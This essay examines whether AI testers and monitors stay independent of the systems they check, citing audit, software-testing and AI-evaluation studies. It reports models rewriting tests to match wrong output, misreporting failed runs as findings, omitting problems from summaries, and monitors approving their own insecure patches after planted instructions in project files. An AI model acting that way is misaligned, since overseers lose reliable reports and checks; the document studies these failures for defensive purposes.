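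Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system placed 39% of plants just inside the particulate limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The firm had the same expertise at both sets of plants, so a lack of skill can't explain the false reports. The difference was how much the firm stood to gain or lose by telling the truth.

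About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

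A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Honest audits seem to have led some of the worst polluters to pollute less without bringing many more plants within the limits.

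The researchers also introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show what random assignment would have achieved alone. Higher pay may have mattered, since it covered the cost of doing the work properly. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor for a good report.

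Governments have since adopted part of the package. J-PAL reports that Gujarat began assigning auditors at random by computer in 2015. India's 2025 national audit rules also use random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

Adding inspections without choosing them better did much less. In a companion experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose its own visits, it might inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit. In the researchers' simulations, targeted inspections by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number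 of random ones.

In Gujarat, choosing auditors at random helped, but choosing inspection sites at random was wasteful because the regulator already had some useful knowledge of where to look. The regulator also had no stake in a plant's reputation. An AI that built a system may also know where to look, but its knowledge comes with the builder's misunderstandings and perhaps the builder's incentives.

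### Knowledge and motive in an AI tester

The experiments on positive test bias and the drop in misread requirements at NASA mainly concern knowledge, meaning how testers interpret a specification and what they think of trying. The Gujarat trial mainly concerns motive. The results of the laboratory's 1992 change and the Langley study can't be attributed to either knowledge or motive, because the testers also differed in experience, timing or effort.

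An AI tester can share the builder's knowledge without sharing its motive to defend weeks of work. A fresh copy of the builder can still misread a requirement in the same way, and Gujarat's remedies would not prevent that. A tester who reads the requirement differently might catch the mistake, and NASA's independent team seems to have provided such a reading.

A model from another company may read the requirement correctly, but the team that wants to release the product could try several testing models and keep the most lenient, much as Gujarat's factories shopped for auditors. This can happen even if money doesn't influence the testing model, because the incentive acts on the people who choose it.

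The way human auditors were paid under the old system also affected what they knew, because many had probably never taken the measurements they reported. An AI that has learned in training to finish quickly might similarly skip a slow test and report a plausible result. Studies of people can't show how often an AI would do this. But Gujarat's engineers could measure the same chimney again without finding out why an auditor's figure was wrong, and people can likewise repeat a random sample of an AI's tests.

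## When the tester has seen the builder's work

Myers worried that a programmer who misread a requirement would carry the misreading into the tests. The main danger of shared context is that an AI tester, by reading the builder's code, can pick up a misreading it would never have made itself.

Suppose a shop's specification says that delivery costs £4 but is free on orders of £50 or more. The builder reads this as "more than £50" and writes:

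```python
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4
```

This function gives the right answer except on an order of exactly £50, where it charges £4 instead of nothing. Here are three tests someone might write for it.

| Test | Expected charge | Actual charge | Triggers the fault? | Detects the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An £80 order | £0 | £0 | No | No |
| A £50 order, with the answer taken from the code | £4 | £4 | Yes | No |
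| A £50 order, with the answer taken from the specification | £0 | £4 | Yes | Yes |

The £80 order doesn't trigger the fault. Both £50 orders do, but the first test passes because its expected answer came from the code. Only the test based on the specification detects the fault. The test based on the code is arguably worse than no test, because it will fail when somebody corrects the function, and that person may conclude that the correction was wrong.

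Giving the tester the code is normal practice. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research survey, found that 75% of the methods that use a model to write expected test results put the program under test in the prompt, while only 30% included a specification.

### Testing faulty programs with and without the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much seeing the code harms a model's tests when the code is wrong. Researchers had reported in 2024 that models write worse expected results when the prompt contains faulty code. The 2026 paper examined whether the same thing happens in an ordinary programming session, where a model writes a program and the user then asks it for tests.

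They used five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks came from three collections of Python problems: HumanEval+ (164 problems), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140). Each problem has a written description, a correct solution and a set of tests. BigCodeBench is the closest to real work because its problems often require outside software libraries.

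The researchers needed programs with faults that weren't too obvious. They had each model write ten solutions to every problem, ran the solutions against the collection's own tests, and discarded any that were correct, crashed, or failed more than half of the tests. If several solutions to a problem remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote tests under four conditions. In three, the model started a new conversation and saw only the description, only the faulty program, or both. In the fourth, the researchers put the faulty program into the conversation as the model's own reply to the description, then asked the model for tests.

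Two details of the method made the comparison fairer. The models could revise a test only to make it run. Many test-writing tools also revise tests that fail, which removes tests that found faults. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one, so a test with a wrong expected answer earned no credit.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written with the faulty code in view detected about 14%. All five models did worse when they could see the code, and the table shows by how many percentage points.

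| Model | Description and code, fresh conversation | Continued conversation | Code in view, summarised first | Code in view, step-by-step reasoning | Code in view, tests checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
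| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

All of these losses were statistically significant. The last three columns show attempts to improve the tests with better instructions. The model either summarised the program before testing it, reasoned about the expected behaviour before writing the tests (chain-of-thought prompting), or drafted the tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them (chain-of-verification). None of these closed the gap. Summarising the program made the loss larger for every model, perhaps because a careful summary of a faulty program includes the fault.

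Giving the models the description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The models still mostly followed the program, even though the description stated the correct requirement.

The first two columns are similar. A model lost about as much from reading the faulty program in a fresh conversation as from continuing the conversation that contained it. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't test the difference statistically, but the similarity suggests that clearing the conversation helps little if the model then opens the builder's file.

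Even tests written from a poor description detected more faults than tests written with the code in view. On the MBPP problems, the researchers replaced the descriptions with versions that were incomplete, vaguely worded or badly formatted, and tests written from these detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults.

### The right input with the wrong answer

Less thorough testing doesn't appear to explain why models detect fewer faults when they have the code in front of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests when it checked its tests afterwards, against 4,374 from the description alone, and still detected fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was nearly the same, ranging across the models from 95.7% to 99.2% with the description alone and from 95.3% to 98.9% with the description and the code.

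Comparing triggering with detection is more informative. Konstantinou and colleagues counted a fault as triggered if the outputs that a test checked differed between the faulty and correct programs, whatever the test expected them to be. Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. Models that could see the code were often better at finding an input on which the program went wrong, but then failed to identify the right output. The same thing happened in the £50 test that took its answer from the code.

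So seeing the code seems to harm a model's expected answers more than its choice of inputs. It might even help the model choose inputs, since a line such as `if total > 50` draws attention to orders of exactly £50. The researchers didn't grade the expected answers directly, and concluded only that the quality of those answers probably explains the difference. A direct test would have one model choose inputs after seeing the code, and a second model supply the expected answers without seeing it.

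*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) already divides the work this way, though for another purpose. It keeps the input of any test that triggers a fault and discards the expected result. A model then writes a new expected result from a prompt that includes the problem's description but not the faulty program.

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models worked from requirements alone to write expected results for ten real bugs in a Java library. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. But the researchers had written those requirements by comparing the faulty code with the repaired code, so each one covered the behaviour that mattered. A specification written before the bug existed may well omit that behaviour.

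The 25% and 14% figures come from short, self-contained problems and from models that are smaller or older than the ones a leading developer would probably use. They also concern tests of ordinary programs, not safety tests. Every program in the experiment was faulty, so it can't show whether reading a correct program helps a tester, or how often tests written from a description wrongly fail a correct program. Even in the best condition, the tests missed about three quarters of the faults.

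### Faults that tests protect in large projects

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied much larger programs. They took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, which are widely used libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They planted small faults in and around the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could catch.

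Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for each faulty change. It saw the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to revise each test to make it pass.

Charoosaei and colleagues called a test "fault-enforcing" if it passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, like the test that expects a £4 charge on a £50 order. These tests were several times as common as tests that revealed the fault.

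| Project | Tests that enforced the fault | Tests that revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% |

The remaining tests either passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so the function reported an error whenever someone called it in the default way. The model wrote a test that required the error. A person would probably find it odd that a function should fail by default, but only if they read the test instead of accepting it because it passed.

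The researchers also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to each project. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end of the period. The projects' own tests later caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

The experiment had no comparison group of tests written without seeing the code. The model also revised its tests to make them pass, which would push even a good tester towards approving the fault. Existing tools of this kind discard tests that never pass, so a developer using one would have lost the few tests that revealed a fault. The results therefore describe a common way of working, but they can't show how much of the harm came from seeing the code.

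### When reading the code helps

A tester that reads correct code can learn a lot from it. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) used 90 past bugs from Google's production software. They gave a testing agent the repaired version of each program, removed the existing tests, and told it nothing about the bug. They then ran the agent's tests on the faulty version to see whether any failed.

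One agent wrote its tests straight away and detected 53.4% of the bugs within five runs. A second agent, using the same model, first wrote down what each function required and guaranteed, then wrote tests to match, and detected 63.2%. The study shows that tests written from correct code can catch many real bugs. It doesn't show that reading the code is better than not reading it, because both agents read it.

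The second agent's approach resembles the summaries that failed to help in the experiment on faulty programs. The models and tasks were different, but the results most likely differed because one set of programs was correct and the other was faulty. Tufano and colleagues found that the tests caught 54.9% of bugs when the agent's written account included the behaviour the bug had broken, and only 19.4% when it didn't. An account written from faulty code could leave out that behaviour or describe the fault as intended behaviour.

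In Sion and April's experiment, where every program the builder wrote was correct, reading the program also helped slightly. Fresh copies that read it alongside the specification detected 93.7% of the seeded faults, against 90.6% for copies that saw only the specification. But when copies first wrote tests from the specification and then added more after reading the program, the first stage contributed more. Across all the runs, only the tests from the specification detected the fault in 27 cases, and only the added tests did in seven.

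Whether seeing the code helps may also depend on the model. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, had three models write tests for correct programs, either from the code or from a description of it. Amazon Q's tests accounted for 19% of all the errors in the study when it saw the code and 28% when it saw only the description. GPT-4o's share was lower with the description (6%) than with the code (10%). Most of the errors were failed checks, which on a correct program usually mean that the expected answer was wrong.

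A tester can also read faulty code safely if it knows what is wrong. *DPIAgent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests to reproduce bugs that users have reported. It reads and runs the faulty program on purpose, but it knows from the bug report which behaviour not to trust. A tester looking for unknown faults doesn't have this information. It should trust the code only if the code is right, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

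### What a tester loses without the code

Withholding the code also has drawbacks, including false alarms. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory equipment. The same model wrote the tests beforehand in a separate conversation, so they couldn't copy a mistake from the program.

The researchers checked these tests by running 138 sets of them on programs they knew to be correct. About 84% of the individual expected outputs were right, but 63 of the sets had at least one wrong expected output and would have failed a correct program. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that separate conversations control "information flow, not semantic independence", so the same misreading can appear in both of them.

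The tests were still useful for choosing among several candidate programs. Choosing by test results turned 49 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, compared with taking the first candidate that passed a basic check.

Sion and April found far fewer wrong tests, between 0.7% and 2.3% of those their verifiers wrote. But one wrong test is enough to block a release. Tests written from the specification alone would have blocked a correct program in six of 15 runs, and the two-stage tests in eight.

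Those counts leave out a larger problem with the researchers' own test software, which had been marking a class of valid tests as failures. In one run the builder refused to change its program and correctly explained that the verifier's tests were running without the values they needed. Without complaints like this, the mistake might have gone unnoticed. A builder can therefore help by disputing test results, even if it has no say in what the right answers are.

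The other drawback is missing information. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, asked AI agents to write tests for eight real projects from the developers' written requirements. The researchers always hid the code for the behaviour under test, and sometimes hid the rest of the project's code as well.

They judged the tests against those the projects' own developers had written. The standard was strict, since a test counted as adequate only if it passed on the real program and caught every planted fault that the developers' test caught.

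OpenAI's Codex running a DeepSeek model produced the most passing tests. It produced them for 82.8% of requirements when it could see the rest of the code and 75.4% when it couldn't, but its share of adequate tests was almost the same, at 33.8% and 33.7%. Across all eight combinations of agent, model and settings, seeing the rest of the code raised that share by at most 3.7 percentage points. Seeing the code seems to have helped the agents write tests that ran properly more than it helped them decide what to check.

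Qi and colleagues traced 90% to 99% of the passing but inadequate tests to incomplete requirements, which left the starting conditions unclear or didn't state the expected result. A tester who can't see the code depends on the specification for both, so hiding the code works best when somebody has written the specification for a reader who doesn't know the system.

### Testers that can run the program but not read it

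A tester can have some access to the program without seeing its code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied models writing engineering software, such as programs that calculate how a metal plate bends. It first looked at agents that worked alone, writing and testing a program before submitting it. In 249 cases, the submitted program was wrong.

In 28.5% of these cases, the agent's tests shared a mistake or an unchecked assumption with its program. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material property and made the same mistake when working out the expected results. In 12%, the agent changed a test or its reading of the result to fit the program. On another task, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output.

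Other weaknesses were more common. In 73.1% of the cases the agent had tested too few kinds of situation, and in 70.3% it had relied on general checks that a wrong program could also pass. AI judges assigned these labels, and the first three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, so the percentages are approximate. They still suggest that a separate tester could help both by avoiding the builder's mistakes and by trying things the builder didn't think of.

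Hamdi and colleagues then gave the two jobs to separate agents. The tester worked in a separate conversation and wrote tests from the specification. It could run the program but not read its code, and nobody could submit the program without the tester's approval. When a test failed, the tester explained the problem to the programming agent in words, without sharing the test.

In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that matched a known solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra then tried other shapes and forces and found several failures. In one test, it moved every point on the object's edge by the same amount. The inside should have moved by that amount too, but a point in the middle ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an error in one of its formulas and corrected it.

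Reliability here is the estimated chance that three attempts at a task all succeed. With Astra as programmer and Fable as tester, the figure was 88.8%, and with the roles reversed it was 84.7%. The best agent working alone, Claude Opus 5, reached 78.8%.

This comparison is only suggestive because it covers 17 tasks and the researchers never ran Fable or Astra alone as agents that could test and revise their programs. When each model wrote a program in one go, Fable reached 79.4% and Astra 68.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra rounds of revision or from combining two strong models, rather than from hiding the code.

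A tester can learn the builder's answers by running the program as well as by reading its code. If it sees the program charge £4 for a £50 order, it might accept £4 as correct. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agents that write a benchmark's tests see neither the reference program nor the results of running it. By default, the test-writing agents also come from a different model family than the agents that write the program.

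The testers in the engineering experiment still made mistakes with their more limited access. They approved 170 programs, of which 16 were wrong.

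## When the tester judges its own work

Even a good scenario needs a way to decide whether the system passed. A simple comparison is enough when a program charges £4 instead of £0, but many safety tests have no single right answer. If a coding agent deletes a folder while tidying a project, a person or a model has to read the record and judge whether that was reasonable. Developers often give this job to a judge model, which may be the same model that deleted the folder.

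Researchers have described three ways in which a model can go easy on its own work, and people often confuse them.

| Effect | What the model does | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Scores its own output above equally good output from others | Have several models score the same set of answers |
| Self-attribution bias | Rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own | Show the same action as the model's earlier turn and in a fresh conversation |
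| Self-correction blind spot | Leaves a mistake in its own text that it would correct in somebody else's | Put the same mistake in the model's answer and in a user's message |

Each can occur without the others. Suppose a model wrote one of two equally good summaries of a news story. In a fresh conversation, it reads both with no names on them and scores its own higher. This is self-preference alone, because the conversation doesn't present either summary as the model's own and neither contains a mistake to correct.

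### Rating an action just after taking it

The best evidence on self-attribution bias comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real programming problems. The researchers picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that some patches would look plausible but be wrong. They ran the official tests to see which patches worked, and asked the models to rate how correct each patch was.

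The models gave their ratings under three conditions. In the first, the user presented the patch in a fresh conversation without naming its author. In the "same turn" condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the "previous turn" condition, the patch appeared as the model's last reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1, and coin flips score 0.5.

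The AUROC was 0.99 in fresh conversations, meaning the ratings ordered about 1 pair in 100 wrongly. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition (about 8 wrong pairs in 100) and 0.89 in the same-turn condition (about 11 in 100).

The AUROC fell because the models raised their ratings of failing patches more than their ratings of working ones. Raising every rating by two points would have left it unchanged, because the order of the patches would have stayed the same. Extra knowledge should have made the ratings more accurate, so the drop also counts against the innocent explanation that a model rates its own patch higher because it knows more about it.

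The researchers also hid malicious instructions in the project files, disguised as comments from the software's maintainers. They kept the cases where a model obeyed and wrote insecure code, then asked a monitor (a model that checks actions for danger) whether to approve the patch. In one setting, the monitor was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own work.

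Some individual ratings changed completely. In a simulated office, models handled a company's email and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

The effect appeared even with multiple-choice questions. Models rated every option, chose one, and then rated all the options again, this time rating the one they had chosen higher.

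### Labels, saved examples and longer reasoning

Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in fresh conversations and varied only the stated author. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the model had actually written the patch earlier in the conversation.

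The problem is easy to miss because developers usually test a monitor on saved examples that other models or people wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches were placed in the conversation as Sonnet's own replies. If a developer set an approval threshold from that result and then had Sonnet monitor its own work, the threshold would let through more bad patches than expected.

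Tests on saved examples sometimes reveal the bias too. In 200 fixed scenarios about phishing emails, fake virus warnings and similar hazards, some models rated an action as less risky when it was presented as their own.

Giving the model longer to think didn't consistently change the bias either. The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code, and longer reasoning weakened the bias only in some cases. They suggest this is because a long stretch of reasoning makes the earlier action look less like something the model has just done.

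These experiments used short, simple conversations, so they can't show how large the effect is after an agent has worked for hours. Models also seldom do something extremely harmful unprompted, so the researchers had few natural cases to study. Most of the ten models are well behind the ones developers now use. The evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing, but the figures may not hold for current models or longer tasks.

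A developer can rule out bad intentions and still have a monitor that is too lenient to be reliable. Khullar and colleagues point out that their models were very unlikely to be scheming, yet the models let their own bad actions through much as a scheming model might. This weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for discounting the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 influencing its own evaluation, which was that Anthropic had found no sign of dangerous goals.

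Asking for a rating in the same conversation is practical for developers because it is easy and saves computation. The computer can reuse its processing of the earlier text, which a fresh conversation would have to repeat.

### Mistakes a model would correct for somebody else

Self-attribution bias affects how a model rates its work, but a model may also fail to notice its mistakes while it is still working. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error in their own answer and in text from outside. Errors in outside text prompted 179.5% more correcting words, such as "but" and "however", on one set of maths problems and 73.6% more on another set.

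*Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models, meaning that the models missed roughly two thirds of the errors in their own text that they could correct in someone else's. They were able to correct these errors, since they corrected more when forced to continue with a word like "but".

None of those 14 models was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Self-Correction Bench* links the blind spot to training data with few examples of people or models correcting themselves. Reasoning models are trained on many such examples, so 64.5% is probably too high an estimate for the models that now do most safety testing.

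Current models still misread their own work, however. The research group Epoch AI asks models to do its staff's ordinary tasks, including planning and running research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

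This may or may not be a self-correction blind spot. Finding out would require giving GPT-6 Astra the same flawed experiment, presented as someone else's work, and seeing whether it noticed the problem with the budget. Either way, the mistake is worrying in a safety tester, because in a test of dangerous capabilities, a run that ends too early looks like a failure by a model that can't do the task.

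Anthropic tests whether its models report faults in their own coding work. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes giving a model the record of a coding session that had problems, such as failed tests or missing features. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seems to have done a great job. Opus 4.8 left out important problems in 3.7% of cases, several times less often than Claude Mythos Preview.

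That is a real improvement, but the models hadn't done the work they were summarising. Anthropic had placed ready-made sessions in the conversation, which it acknowledges is a weakness of the test. Khullar and colleagues found that their monitors often looked better on this kind of material.

### When a model's work deserves its high marks

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models score article summaries and try to identify which were their own. The researchers found a link between a model's ability to recognise its own text and its preference for that text. GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries.

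A model that prefers its own work isn't necessarily biased, because the work may be better. Suppose model A writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and model B writes answers worth 7. If A gives itself 9 and B 7, both scores are accurate, even though A seems to favour itself by two points. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing raw scores in this way can suggest self-preference where none exists.

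Researchers have addressed this with a separate estimate of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a model gives its own answer and subtracts a trusted "gold" score for the same answer. In the example, A's score and the gold score are both 9, so the measured bias is zero. The method is only as good as the gold scores, which are themselves estimates.

Researchers can also measure self-preference by comparing a model's ratings of its own answers with other models' ratings of the same answers. By this measure, *UDA* (2025) found that self-preference ranged from -38% to +90% on one popular set of questions. The negative figures came from models that rated their own answers lower than other models did, so a developer has to measure self-preference for each judge.

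In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight favoured their own answers. Two Qwen models came last in the combined rankings, with average positions of about 6.5 and 7 out of 8, so the quality of their answers can hardly justify their preference. Neither the order of the answers nor telling the judges who wrote them explained the bias.

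These results don't explain why a judge prefers its own answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) sets out several possibilities. The model may recognise the text as its own, or the text may just be familiar. Or the model may favour a certain style, which it uses in its own writing and would also rate highly in anyone else's. A more dangerous possibility in medicine is that the model repeats its own error when judging. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will write that the drug is safe and then mark that answer as correct.

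A judge's preference for its own answer does the most damage when that answer is wrong. Khullar and colleagues cite *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which used questions with checkable answers and found that self-preference caused a disproportionate share of judging errors when the judge's own answer was wrong. A strong model may be right to prefer its own answer most of the time but still fail to catch its few wrong answers, which are the ones people most need it to catch.

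*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that handle images as well as text. All of them showed some self-preference, though GPT-4o showed relatively little. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference answer significantly affected its bias in most cases.

In a study of job applications, models also favoured résumés they had written over human ones, even when quality was controlled (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?*, 2025). The bias against human résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across the major models.

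*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. On those tasks, a model that preferred its own output to an employee's would usually be wrong.

A model could prefer its own work because it has poor taste, without any favouritism. In Epoch's October tests, Claude Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. A model that likes cluttered charts will make them and also score them highly. Asking it to judge an equally cluttered chart by somebody else would distinguish poor taste from favouritism. The distinction may not matter much for a safety test, since either can lead a judge to pass the same bad work.

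In most of these studies, models judge which answer is better, whereas a safety judge usually decides whether an action was acceptable. So a bias of 1.22 places in medical rankings may not predict how a model will score an action such as deleting a folder.

### Anthropic's test for favouritism

Anthropic uses Claude models to review records of what other Claude models did, so it tests whether they favour one another. Anthropic describes the method in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A weaker Claude model that is not being tested produces records of an agent at work. In some of them, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions.

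The grader scores how safely the agent behaved. Anthropic identifies the agent in the grader's instructions as either Claude or another company's leading model, then compares the average scores. The records are the same in both cases, so a difference in their quality can't explain a gap in the scores. Anthropic also varies whether it reminds the grader that it is Claude, and whether the grader can reason before scoring.

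| Grader | Extra leniency towards work labelled as Claude's, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four variants |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1, not significantly different from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Small but significant, at most 0.4 |
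| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable |

The results for the last two models come from the Opus 4.8 card. The test can detect favouritism, since it found some in Haiku 4.5, and it gives good evidence that the stronger models don't award extra points just because of the name Claude. If a model were inclined to protect related models on purpose, that might show up here.

The main objection to Anthropic's test is that it changes only the stated author. Khullar and colleagues found that models were much more lenient towards actions they had just taken, but that stated authorship barely affected their ratings. A model could therefore have that bias and still score close to zero on Anthropic's test. The medical judges also favoured their own answers, and being told who wrote them didn't explain the preference.

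The test also can't detect a mistake that the grader and the target share. Suppose an agent finds a password in a file and uses it without asking. A human expert might score this 3 out of 10, but a Claude grader that makes the same mistake as the agent might give it 9. If it gives the same score whether the label names Claude or a rival, the measured bias is zero even though the score is six points too high.

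Anthropic deliberately used another model's records so that the test wouldn't also measure whether graders could recognise their own writing. But its stated worry was that Claude might recognise a related model by its idiosyncrasies and grade it leniently. In this test, graders learn the author from a label instead of having to work it out from the text, so the test measures how they grade once they know the author. It doesn't measure any effect of the text itself.

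The same card reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored how closely Mythos Preview followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic cited its earlier self-preference test as evidence that the grader's biases had little effect on these scores, but acknowledged that a model may score well simply because it reasons like its grader. The self-preference test doesn't address that concern, but having people or another company's model score a sample of the same records would.

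### What a fresh conversation cures

Moving the judging to a fresh conversation largely removes self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, and it is one of the easiest precautions to take. The developer copies the record of the action into a new conversation and asks for a rating there. The first of the five arrangements, in which the builder tests its own work in the same conversation, lacks this protection.

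Reviewing work in a separate session probably also reduces the self-correction blind spot, because the model then sees its mistake as somebody else's text. *Cross-Context Review* proposes separate sessions for producing and reviewing work for this reason, but it didn't measure the blind spot directly.

The new conversation also has to exclude the model's earlier verdicts. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, in a new conversation, to review a draft of the safety findings for Opus 4.8, and gave it access to many of the company's internal discussions. When it wasn't specifically asked to avoid material about its own review of the previous model, it found that material and wrote a very similar review. Anthropic solved this by telling it which material to avoid, though withholding the material would have been safer.

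A fresh conversation helps much less with self-preference, which appears even when judges see answers with no names attached. It also doesn't change what the model believes or fails to notice. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers trained small models to have a hidden quirk, such as an interest in Italian food, and built auditing tools from similar models. A tool with the same Italian-food quirk detected it with an accuracy of only about 0.19, compared with 0.65 for a tool with no quirk.

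## When tester and target come from the same model family

An auditing tool that shares its target's quirk is an extreme case of correlated errors, where two models err on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Using a tester from another company helps with the blind spots within a model family only if the other company's model makes different mistakes. In the 1980s, engineers faced the same question about whether different human programmers make different mistakes.

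### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Some engineers also hoped to use a second version as a test oracle. They would run both versions on thousands of inputs and accept any answer they agreed on. Both ideas assume that separately written programs fail independently. If they do, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 should both fail on only one in a million.

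Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads radar points and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile, producing 241 yes-or-no results in the process. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted 28th version.

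Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as 0.

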